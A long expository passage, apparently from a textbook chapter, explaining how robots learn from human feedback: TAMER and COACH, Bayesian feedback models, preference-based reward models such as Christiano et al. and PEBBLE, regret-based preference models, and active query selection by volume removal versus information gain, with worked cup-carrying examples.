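Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and lets the trace accumulate without decay. Shah and colleagues prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, in general to a local optimum or a saddle point. The proof for advantage feedback also shows why such a long trace can be harmless. If the robot follows its policy, the advantages of its later actions average zero, so the undeserved credit that earlier actions receive cancels out. If a teacher gives more praise than blame, the feedback no longer averages zero, and a long trace could then favour behaviour that keeps earning praise, much like the positive circuits in the TAMER experiments.

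In Shah and colleagues' simulated 10-by-10 grid, where a formula supplied the feedback instead of a person, E-COACH learned well from all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantage feedback. Shah and colleagues note that TAMER had coped well with advantage feedback in MacGlashan's simulations, so that difficulty isn't inevitable. More generally, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, by Bahrpeyma (2026), describes as unresolved the relation between how quickly a reward signal adapts and how stably the agent learns.

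### Five behaviours for a TurtleBot

The robot in MacGlashan and colleagues' main test could drive forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. It saw the world through a camera, and the teacher could not see the image features it acted on. The teacher, one of the researchers, used a Nintendo Wii controller and trained five behaviours with the same settings:

| Behaviour | What the robot should do | COACH | TAMER |
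|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far away, back off when it is near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back off when the ball is near, turn away when it is far | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Drive to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Drive to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

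COACH took less than two minutes to train each behaviour, including the time to check that it worked. The last two tests built on simpler skills. For the alternate behaviour, the teacher trained the robot to approach the ball and turn away from it, then did the same with the cylinder. With TAMER, the robot lost part of the ball training while learning about the cylinder, and it drifted off course on its way back. Robots trained with TAMER also tended to lose earlier training in the other tasks, and the teacher had to repeat feedback.

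For cylinder navigation, the teacher used luring, a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the teacher then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. When it arrived, the teacher pressed +4 to reinforce the whole trip, and afterwards COACH drove the robot to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER spread each press over actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so it had no way to reward a whole trip. TAMER's failure on this task is therefore evidence for the long trace, but little evidence about whether people's scores express an advantage. The forgetting is more relevant to that question. These are qualitative results from one expert who deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing returns, the strategies COACH was designed for. The robot also ran a variant that adjusts the preference for each action directly, which the convergence argument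 for the basic update doesn't automatically cover.

### Feedback that isn't about the past

TAMER and COACH differ in what they take a score to measure, but both apply it to something the robot has already done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal examined that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, using Sophie's Kitchen, a platform on which people control the reward signal of a simulated robot. People used the signal both to give feedback on past actions and to guide the robot towards what it should do next. If a teacher presses the button to encourage the cup-carrying arm to turn towards the shelf, either algorithm will reinforce whatever the arm was doing before the turn.

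The researchers responded by modifying the robot to accept guidance as well as rewards. The project's own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, reports that agents designed around such habits learned faster and better, and that people changed their reward strategy as they came to understand the agent. It recommends that the agent show what it intends to do, for example by looking at an object before reaching for it. This would presumably help COACH too, since its teachers have to estimate the robot's policy.

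Another approach treats feedback as evidence about which action the teacher considers right. MacGlashan and colleagues place two earlier algorithms in this group, Policy Shaping (which shares only its name with the teaching strategy) and Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL). Suppose presses are correct 80% of the time, and path A starts with a 50% chance of being the one the teacher wants. Bayes' rule raises this to 80% after one approving press and to 94% after two. A weaker press can't cause unlearning here, because the algorithm counts approvals instead of averaging their sizes.

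SABL also learns how often a teacher gives explicit praise or blame, which makes silence informative. If a teacher punishes 90% of wrong actions but praises only 20% of right ones, silence is eight times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. But both algorithms assume that the right action stays the same. If a teacher approves of A three times because it is better than C, the probability that A is right rises to 98%. Once the robot has discovered B, the teacher must disapprove of A three times just to bring that probability back to 50%.

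Psychologists have asked a related question about people who teach children and dogs. Ho (2015) examined whether teachers expect a learner to maximise rewards, as standard reinforcement learning models do, or to interpret them. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* found that teachers who could use only praise and criticism to guide naive learners' choices tended to structure their feedback as communication. This is a reason not to add up scores as if they were rewards. It doesn't decide between the advantage and the evidence reading, since a teacher can communicate either "this is right" or "this is better than before".

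### Absolute scores in a card game

An experiment published in 2025 gives some support to TAMER's assumption. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, had 36 people score a robot from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("excellent") as it played Set. In this game, the player looks for three cards whose number, shape, colour and fill are each all the same or all different. The robot followed a script and made several wrong selections on each of eight boards before finding the solution.

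A linear formula, fitted separately to each person, explained on average 84% of the variation in their scores from two numbers: how many of the three selected cards belonged to the solution and how many of the four features satisfied the rules. The formula did not include what the robot had done before. Twenty people gave significant weight to both numbers, nine only to the cards and seven only to the features.

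This is weaker evidence against COACH than the 84% suggests. Correct selections scored 9.87 on average and wrong ones 4.20, and that gap accounts for about 57% of the variation in the pooled scores. Georgiou and colleagues also didn't test whether adding the robot's previous attempts would improve the fit. Their script would allow that test, because the same kind of mistake opens the sequence on two boards and comes just before the solution on two others. Participants also knew that the robot would not learn during the session, and they were asked to rate how good each selection was, whereas the dog trainers were asked to change an animal's behaviour with treats and shocks. Teachers may well give absolute grades in the first setting and relative ones in the second. If so, an algorithm that always assumes one or the other will sometimes be wrong.

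Consistent grades can still be poor training data. Georgiou and colleagues used each person's formula to score millions of simulated selections and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. As in TAMER, the option with the highest predicted score counted as the network's answer. On new boards, the networks found the solution 63% of the time on average, with individual networks ranging from 3% to 100%. People who knew more about machine learning, or had played Set before, did not produce significantly better formulas for training the networks.

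## Comparing pairs of video clips: learning a reward model from preferences

With TAMER and COACH, a robot learns only while a teacher is watching it. This works for a robot on wheels that needs ten minutes of training, but a simulated robot that learns to run by trial and error can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. They trained a neural network on those judgements as a reward model, which supplied the rewards for everything else. Each judgement was a choice between two short video clips, because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

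### Acting, comparing and fitting

The system runs several processes at once. The policy acts in a simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm improves it using rewards predicted by the reward model. Meanwhile, the system cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The system then fits the reward model to all the answers so far except the "can't tells", and the policy continues training on the updated rewards.

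The reward model consists of three networks trained on different samples of the answers, and the policy receives the average of their outputs as its reward. Disagreement between the networks also helps to choose which clips to show (see the next section). For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy that moved at random. The system then asked for comparisons less often as training went on.

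### From a choice to a loss

With two options, the noisy choice model simplifies. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the rewards in the two clips. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $\exp(\beta R_1)$ gives

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_1)}{\exp(\beta R_1) + \exp(\beta R_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(R_1 - R_2))}$$

where $1 \succ 2$ means that the teacher prefers clip 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. In the cup example, the return of path B is 0.5 higher than that of path A, so the teacher picks B over A with probability 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 5. Christiano and colleagues set β to 1.

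To fit the reward model, the algorithm minimises the *cross-entropy loss* over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

The label μ is 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, or ½ for each in a tie. If the model's returns for A and B are correct and β is 1, the loss is 0.47 when the teacher picks B and 0.97 when the teacher picks A. A model that gives every answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

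The teacher judges whole clips, but the network predicts a reward for each step, and a clip of a simulated robot has between 15 and 60 steps. Each comparison pushes the predicted reward up for every step in the chosen clip and down for every step in the rejected one. The size of the push equals the probability the network had assigned to the opposite choice, so a surprising choice changes the network more. One comparison doesn't show which steps made the teacher prefer a clip. The network can learn this only from many comparisons, as some kinds of step appear more often in the chosen clips.

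The basic formula predicts almost no mistakes when one clip is much better than the other. But people who compare hundreds of clips will sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. This is still a crude model of human error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, warns that the algorithm may infer preferences poorly when it has no information about how, or how strongly, a teacher departs from rational choice.

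### Eight simulated robots and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight standard simulated tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move forward. The agents had no access to the benchmark's reward function. Contractors who did not know the algorithm labelled six of the tasks, and one of the researchers labelled the other two. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the benchmark's reward. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour. However, the result from human feedback on each task comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs.

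The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was the ant task, where human labels worked significantly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an ant that was standing upright.

Those instructions limit what the experiment can show about human preferences. For the hopper, contractors had to favour whichever robot's centre moved further to the right, and use its height to break ties. Because they were applying somebody else's rule, the result shows that people can use comparisons to communicate a known objective to an agent, but not whether they can communicate what they want when nobody has written it down.

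The researchers themselves taught the hopper to do a backflip, a task with no reward function, by comparing 900 pairs of video clips in less than an hour. It learned to flip, land upright and repeat. With another 800 comparisons, also in under an hour, they taught a two-legged "half-cheetah" to move forward on one leg.

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons were better than scores for the learning algorithm itself. A program scored each clip with its exact total reward, and the network learned to predict that score. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons. The scores were exact, so human inconsistency can't explain the difference. They think scores did worse because the rewards varied a lot in size, which made them hard to predict. On Atari games, where they kept only the sign of the rewards, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

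### How PEBBLE uses fewer labels

An untrained robot mostly twitches, so it is hard to judge which of two clips is better. The reinforcement learning algorithms in the 2017 system also wasted older data by learning only from the policy's latest behaviour. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed both problems.

Before anyone gives feedback, a PEBBLE agent explores for 10,000 steps with a reward for novelty. In each state, this reward is the logarithm of the distance to the $k$-th nearest state among those it has already visited:

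$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

The agent therefore seeks out unfamiliar positions, and the teacher's first comparisons are between more varied movements.

PEBBLE then learns with an *off-policy* algorithm, which can reuse all of the agent's past experience. But the stored experience includes rewards from older versions of the reward model. If the arm once carried the cup at a steep tilt and the old model gave this a high reward, the policy would keep learning from that mistake after the model had improved. PEBBLE therefore recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, but leaves the teacher's answers as they are.

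Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks, using a program as the teacher. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched an agent that learned from the true reward with the same algorithm. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer learning algorithm, had at least as many labels but did worse than an agent that used that algorithm with the true reward. PEBBLE also matched the true-reward agent on six simulated manipulation tasks. In tests on a four-legged robot, relabelling alone helped a lot, and adding exploration helped further. Adding the exploration phase to the 2017 method also improved it on two of the three walking and running tasks.

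Lee and colleagues also acted as teachers, comparing one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, while the 2017 project used 900. These figures are hard to compare because the two projects used different benchmark suites and neither measured how good the flips were. Lee and colleagues also taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200 comparisons.

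### When the policy finds the reward model's mistakes

The search for a better policy tends to end up where the reward model's predictions are too high. Suppose the teacher has only compared cup paths with the same tilt, like A and B. The reward model might then have the right weight for height, −1, but a weight of 0 for tilt. If the search finds a path D, with a height of 0.1 and a tilt of 0.9, the model predicts a return of −0.1 for D and −0.3 for B, so the robot switches to D and spills the drink. The true return of D is −1.9. The model made this error despite fitting all the teacher's answers, because none of them compared paths with different tilts.

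If the teacher sees a clip of D next to a clip of B, the mistake is easy to correct. This is why Christiano and colleagues kept asking for comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the labels at the start instead, the agents performed poorly. In the video game Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley went on and on. The early labels were still correct, but they were about a beginner's behaviour, and the policy had since reached situations that no label covered. In the Atari experiments, the researchers used only the latest 3,000 labels so that newer answers would have enough influence.

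Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way, and preferences can correct the failure. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated walker got the maximum benchmark reward by walking on one leg. They then used 200 comparisons to teach it to walk on both legs.

Asking for more comparisons doesn't help if the clips mislead the teacher. For example, if a simulated hand has to grasp a ball and every clip is filmed from the same camera, a hand hovering between the camera and the ball may look as if it is holding the ball. The teacher prefers that clip, the reward model learns to predict the preference correctly, and the policy learns to hover. Nothing in these preferences would make the three networks disagree, so measuring their disagreement won't reveal the problem. A second camera probably would.

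Some properties don't appear in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed the standard penalty for large motor torques from their simulated robot tasks because people can't see torque. On a real arm, which wears out and uses power, somebody would have to add the penalty back by hand. Clips can also be too short to judge. Agents that learned the game Qbert from human comparisons did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per second of video, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which people spent most of their time judging the clip rather than working out what was happening.

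### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

A short clip also doesn't show where the movement leads, and teachers may or may not consider this. The model above assumes they don't, since it only adds up the rewards inside each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by *regret*, the return lost by taking the clip's actions instead of the best possible ones.

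Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy would get from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big]$$

The probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 has the same form as before, with $\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1$ in place of the difference between the summed rewards.

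Suppose the cup is five steps from the shelf and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip, the arm moves the cup two steps closer, and in another it moves the cup two steps further away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance. If both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, the two models make the same prediction, so a choice between the complete cup paths A and B can't show which model is right.

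Regret is closely related to the advantage in COACH, but it compares an action with the best the robot could do, so an imperfect action isn't rated worse as the robot improves.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers a game in which they drove a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each road cell cost a dollar or two. After playing the game, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, the choices still depended on how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened (a correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), which summed reward can't explain.

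The regret model also predicted the choices better overall, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement over the summed-reward model is small. The regret model gave the participants' answers a geometric mean probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model gave them about 54%.

The choice of model affected policy learning most when there were few labels. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model usually performed slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than moving at random without that batch.

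Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies, and that this isn't always true of preferences based on summed reward. The simplest counterexample is a constant added to every reward. If the reward for each step is −1, the best policy is to finish quickly. Adding 2 makes it +1, which creates the positive circuits problem known from TAMER. But the constant adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so the predicted preferences don't change. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every attempt the same length. A robot that fell over received a penalty, and the attempt continued.

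In another counterexample, a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some other amount. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a teacher who always picks the clip with the higher reward will prefer the win to the safe action and the safe action to the loss, so the answers are the same even though the best policy is different. If the teacher makes mistakes, their frequency gives some information about the size of the rewards, but a perfectly consistent teacher gives none.

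The regret model may not suit every task. It assumes that teachers recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in a task they don't know well. It also requires the value of the best policy for every reward function the algorithm considers during training. Knox and colleagues approximate this for linear rewards, but doing so would be much harder with a large network that learns from camera images. Their evidence from people also comes from a single small game with a known objective and no element of chance.

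People's answers may also depend on what the researcher asks for. The 2017 contractors were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which pushes them towards judging clips by summed reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that people's training and the interface can influence which kind of preference they express.

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, the network learns optimal advantages instead of rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch, which arises because the two formulas are identical except that one adds up rewards and the other adds up optimal advantages. The best action in each state should then get a value of 0 and every other action a negative value. A robot could take the action with the highest value at each step, without looking ahead, as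 a TAMER agent does. If it adds up the values instead, a small constant error that makes the best actions slightly positive is enough to bring back the positive circuits.

### Preferences on real arms

Recent work applies preferences to physical robots whose policies are large pretrained networks. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "which is better overall?" is a hard question about a long task. If one attempt moves a slice of toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, two sensible people may disagree about which is better.

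In their system, the teacher watches two complete attempts and chooses between them separately on each of several criteria, such as speed, hygiene or plating quality. A vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, receives the video and the name of a criterion and predicts a score. It learns from the same pairwise loss as in 2017, with one term per criterion. For the toast task, annotators could make up their own criteria and produced 41 different labels. The other three tasks had fixed lists of criteria.

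The policy learns to reproduce the recorded attempts, good and bad, rather than search for the highest score. Each attempt's score is written into the policy's instructions during training, and at run time the user asks for high scores. The policy has less room to exploit the reward model because it imitates movements the robot has actually made. But Torne and colleagues note that it can be difficult to choose scores high enough to get good behaviour and still within the range of the training data.

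They tested the system on a Franka arm, with about 20 attempts per task for each method. One baseline learned from single overall preferences, with 800 to 1,625 comparisons per task to keep the number of labels roughly comparable. Another used no preferences and imitated the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

| Task | Pairs compared by criterion | Success with several criteria | Success with one overall preference | Success with imitation of successes |
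|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 325 | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Put toast on a plate | 295 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 250 | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | | 75% | 34% | 37% |

Single preferences, the kind of feedback that taught the backflip, were on average no better here than copying successful attempts. The cube task exaggerates the advantage of several criteria, because it tests whether the user can choose a bowl at run time, and a single overall score can't express that choice. Without that task, the gap is still large, with several criteria averaging 73% and the other two methods 39% and 40%. Single preferences did far better in a simulated task with 70 compared pairs, where they succeeded 73% of the time, against 9% for copying successful attempts and 84% for several criteria. So single preferences can work for manipulation,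 but they seem to need a task in which "better" is fairly clear.

The extra labels also take little time, since the teacher watches each pair of videos once and answers several questions about it, which made labelling about 1.85 times as fast per label. The paper doesn't identify the annotators, but it lists preference collection among the work of three of its four authors. People who know what the reward model needs may choose more useful criteria than the owner of a household robot would.

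A different approach does without a reward model. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, taught a two-armed robot to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts in a particular person's style. Nobody compared clips. For each style, the researchers used 60 demonstrations of the wanted way of folding and 60 of an unwanted way. (Some of the wanted ones came from a person taking over during the robot's attempts, a kind of feedback that a later section covers.)

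Their policy is a *diffusion policy*, which produces a movement by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Training adds noise to a recorded movement and measures the policy's error in predicting that noise. The preference methods in the study compare this error with that of a frozen copy of the original policy. They reward the new policy for a smaller error than the copy's on wanted movements and a larger one on unwanted movements. RKO, the method Moletta and colleagues propose, also gives more weight to wanted and unwanted examples that look alike, since the policy is most likely to confuse those.

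They report that the preference methods, particularly RKO, performed better than ordinary fine-tuning and needed fewer demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the wanted demonstrations, so the preference methods had twice as many examples. That advantage is fair if a household already has recordings of the wrong way to fold, but less fair if somebody has to produce them. Without a reward model, the policy has no learned scores to exploit, but the system also can't grade a new attempt by itself.

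A robot that could follow preferences stated in words would not need any of these labels. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with 37 preferences, such as keeping away from a certain object or placing a mug with its handle outward. A largely automatic process with human review produced the demonstrations, and programs and vision-language models judged whether the robot had respected each preference. Current policies struggled to follow preferences they had not trained on. Fine-tuning on demonstrations helped, but the policies still had difficulty with new situations and conflicting preferences. The benchmark includes only preferences that people can put into words, whereas Moletta and colleagues chose cloth folding partly because people find its details hard to describe.

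## Choosing which comparison to ask: active preference learning

However many times the teacher of the cup-carrying arm compares paths A and B, the robot learns nothing about tilt, because both paths have the same tilt. How fast the robot learns therefore depends on which pairs it shows the teacher. In *active learning*, the algorithm chooses its own training data, which here means choosing the next query. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that constructs each pair of trajectories so that the answer will rule out as many reward functions as possible. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in detail.

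### A belief over the weights

The reward is linear, as in the cup example, so the robot only has to learn a list of weights $w$. It keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over all the weights the teacher might have. At the start, every $w$ inside a ball of radius 1 is equally likely. After each answer, the algorithm applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto p(w)\, P(\text{answer} \mid w)$$

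The last factor is the pairwise choice model from the previous section, with β = 1. The weights that give both trajectories the same return form a flat cut through the centre of the ball. An answer lowers the probability of the weights on one side of the cut, but not to zero, because the teacher may have made a mistake. After a few answers the belief has no simple formula, so the algorithm represents it by a set of sampled weight vectors. It draws them with a random walk that spends more time in likely regions.

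To choose the next pair, Sadigh looks at the product $p(w)\,P(\text{answer} \mid w)$ before anyone rescales it to add up to 1. Its total, the *volume*, shrinks with every answer. The algorithm picks the pair that removes the most volume even if the teacher gives the less helpful answer:

$$\max_{\xi_1,\, \xi_2}\ \min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(1 \succ 2 \mid w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(2 \succ 1 \mid w)] \,\big\}$$

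The first term is the volume removed if the teacher picks trajectory 1. It equals the probability, averaged over the belief, that the teacher picks trajectory 2, since the two probabilities add up to 1. So the algorithm searches for the pair whose answer is hardest to predict under that belief, ideally one where both answers are equally likely. Similarly, a good first question in a game of twenty questions splits the possibilities in half.

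The algorithm plans only one question ahead, but Sadigh proves that with three times as many questions as the best possible strategy, it removes at least 95% as much volume. The proof does not account for errors from sampling or from the search for the best pair.

### Questions about driving

Sadigh and her colleagues tested the method on a simulated road with two cars. Each query showed two ways for one car to drive while the other car moved the same way in both. The algorithm also chose the starting positions and the other car's movements, so it could set up situations that rarely occur in recorded driving. Five features described a drive: distance from the edges of the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading, and distance from the other car.

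A program with hidden true weights answered the questions. The measure of success was the average cosine of the angle between the weights in the belief and the true ones,

$$m = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w \cdot w_{\text{true}}}{\lVert w \rVert\, \lVert w_{\text{true}} \rVert}\right]$$

which starts at 0 and would reach 1 if the robot knew the direction of the true weights exactly. One baseline drew two sets of weights from the current belief and showed the best drive for each, in a random situation. Another used volume removal but could only choose from a ready-made set of pairs. The full method did significantly better than both (p < 0.0001), and after 200 questions the belief had settled close to the true weights. When the algorithms could ask about any combination of feature differences, without finding drives that produced them, constructing queries no longer had an advantage over choosing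 from a set. Active selection still helped. The benefit of construction therefore comes from the difficulty of covering all possible drives with a fixed collection.

Participants in the user study answered far fewer questions, only 10 each, and the belief started from a reference distribution instead of a uniform one. They then rated three drives on a seven-point scale, one based on the learned weights, one on slightly altered weights and one on strongly altered weights. They tended to prefer the drive based on the learned weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so, as Sadigh acknowledges, the study doesn't show that people can use the method to get a car that drives the way they personally like. She attributes this to the features and the simulator. The shared starting belief may also have contributed, since ten answers can change it only to a limited extent.

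### How a useless question can look perfect

Suppose the robot asks the teacher to choose between path B and an exact copy of B. Whatever the teacher's weights are, they pick each with probability 1/2, so either answer removes half the volume, the most the formula allows. But the answer halves the probability of every $w$, so after rescaling, the belief is exactly what it was before.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a pair of identical trajectories is always an optimal query for volume removal. It argues that the method had worked in practice because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck at one that scores lower on volume removal but happens to be more informative. Pairs of similar trajectories are also a problem. If a robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the teacher's favourite, asking the teacher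 to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

(Sadigh's implementation replaces the choice model with a faster approximation in which an answer leaves the probability of all weights that agree with it unchanged. If the objective uses this approximation too, identical paths remove nothing. The proof concerns the exact choice model, which Bıyık and colleagues used.)

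### Information gain

Their remedy is to choose the query whose answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about $w$ the most. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*. For a choice between two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the entropy is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

which is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The expected *information gain* of a query $Q$ with answer $q$ is then

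$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the teacher will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the teacher's weights, and it is large when the teacher finds the options hard to tell apart. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the teacher can give confidently. Volume removal accounts only for the robot's uncertainty.

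With $M$ sample weights from the belief, the algorithm computes the gain as

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{q} \sum_{w} P(q \mid Q, w)\, \log_2 \frac{M\, P(q \mid Q, w)}{\sum_{w'} P(q \mid Q, w')}$$

This takes about as much computation as volume removal.

In the cup example, suppose the robot has narrowed the teacher's weights down to two equally likely hypotheses, (−1, −2) and (−1, 0), the second being a teacher who doesn't care about tilt. With β = 5, the possible questions compare as follows:

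| Question | Picks the first path if weights are (−1, −2) | Picks the first path if weights are (−1, 0) | Volume removed at worst | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or A | 92% | 92% | 8% | 0 bits |
| B or C | 99% | 56% | 23% | 0.22 bits |
| A or C | 85% | 10% | 47% | 0.47 bits |
| B or a copy of B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Asking the teacher to compare A with B gives the robot no information because both hypotheses predict the same answer. For B against C, the robot expects the teacher to choose B with a probability of 77%, which is an entropy of 0.77 bits. The teacher's own uncertainty is 0.11 bits under the first hypothesis and 0.99 under the second, or 0.55 on average, so the expected information gain is 0.22 bits. If the teacher is less reliable, with β = 1, the same question gives only about 0.03 bits. At β = 5, the most informative question is A against C because the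 two hypotheses rank these paths in opposite orders, even though the teacher wants neither. Volume removal would rank this question just below the one about B and its copy.

Christiano and colleagues' system, described in the previous section, chooses the pairs of clips for which its three networks' predictions of the teacher's answer differ most, without keeping an explicit belief over weights. This also avoids pairs of identical clips, since every network would give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. But the method only crudely approximates information gain, and Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

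### Do people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two criteria with simulated teachers in four environments, including the driving task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets and a Fetch robot that reaches around obstacles. They used 100 random sets of true weights. Information gain led to faster learning in all four environments, and the simulated teachers gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

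They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features, which were described in plain language, to help them stay consistent. Each then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three environments (p < 0.005). In both simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart.

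After the simulations, participants watched the behaviour each method had learned from their answers and significantly preferred the one learned using information gain (p < 0.05). The Fetch study left this test out because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long. It therefore gives evidence that the questions were easier on a physical robot, but not that the robot learned a better reward. The comparison may also somewhat understate how well Sadigh's original program performs, if its approximation kept it from choosing identical pairs.

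Another way to deal with hard questions is to let the teacher answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in return that the teacher notices:

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\delta + R_2 - R_1)}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\, P(1)\, P(2)$$

With δ = 1, a teacher who sees two identical paths answers "about equal" 46% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 27% of the time. In the simulations, offering the "about equal" option reduced wrong answers for both methods. It also helped volume removal, because identical pairs were no longer optimal, but learning was still faster with information gain.

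The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost in bits and prove that the robot should stop once no question's expected gain exceeds its cost. At a cost of 0.1 bits, the robot in the cup example would ask about A and C if β = 5, but would ask nothing if β = 1, because that question would then yield only 0.03 bits. The theorem doesn't provide a way to convert the teacher's time into bits. Bıyık and colleagues set the cost by trying values on simulated users.

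### When the model of the teacher is wrong

Information gain selects questions that should be easy for the teacher to answer, according to the robot's model of the teacher. Bıyık and colleagues say the accuracy of this model limits their method, and the cup example shows how much damage a wrong β can do.

Suppose the robot assumes β = 5, but the teacher has the weights (−1, −2) and answers with β = 1. Asked about B and C, this teacher picks C 30% of the time. One such answer lowers the robot's probability for the true weights from 50% to 3%. With the right β, it would fall only to 38%. If β were 5, a teacher who cares about tilt would pick B 99% of the time, and one who doesn't would pick it 56% of the time. The actual rate of 70% fits the second teacher much better, so repeating the question pushes the robot's probability for the wrong weights toward 100%.

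Asking about A and C is safer. The teacher picks A 59% of the time, which is closer to the 85% the robot expects under the true weights than to the 10% it expects under the others. A wrong β is most harmful when the hypotheses predict the same winner and differ only in their predicted error rates. Assuming too low a β is less harmful here, because the robot's belief still moves in the right direction but more slowly.

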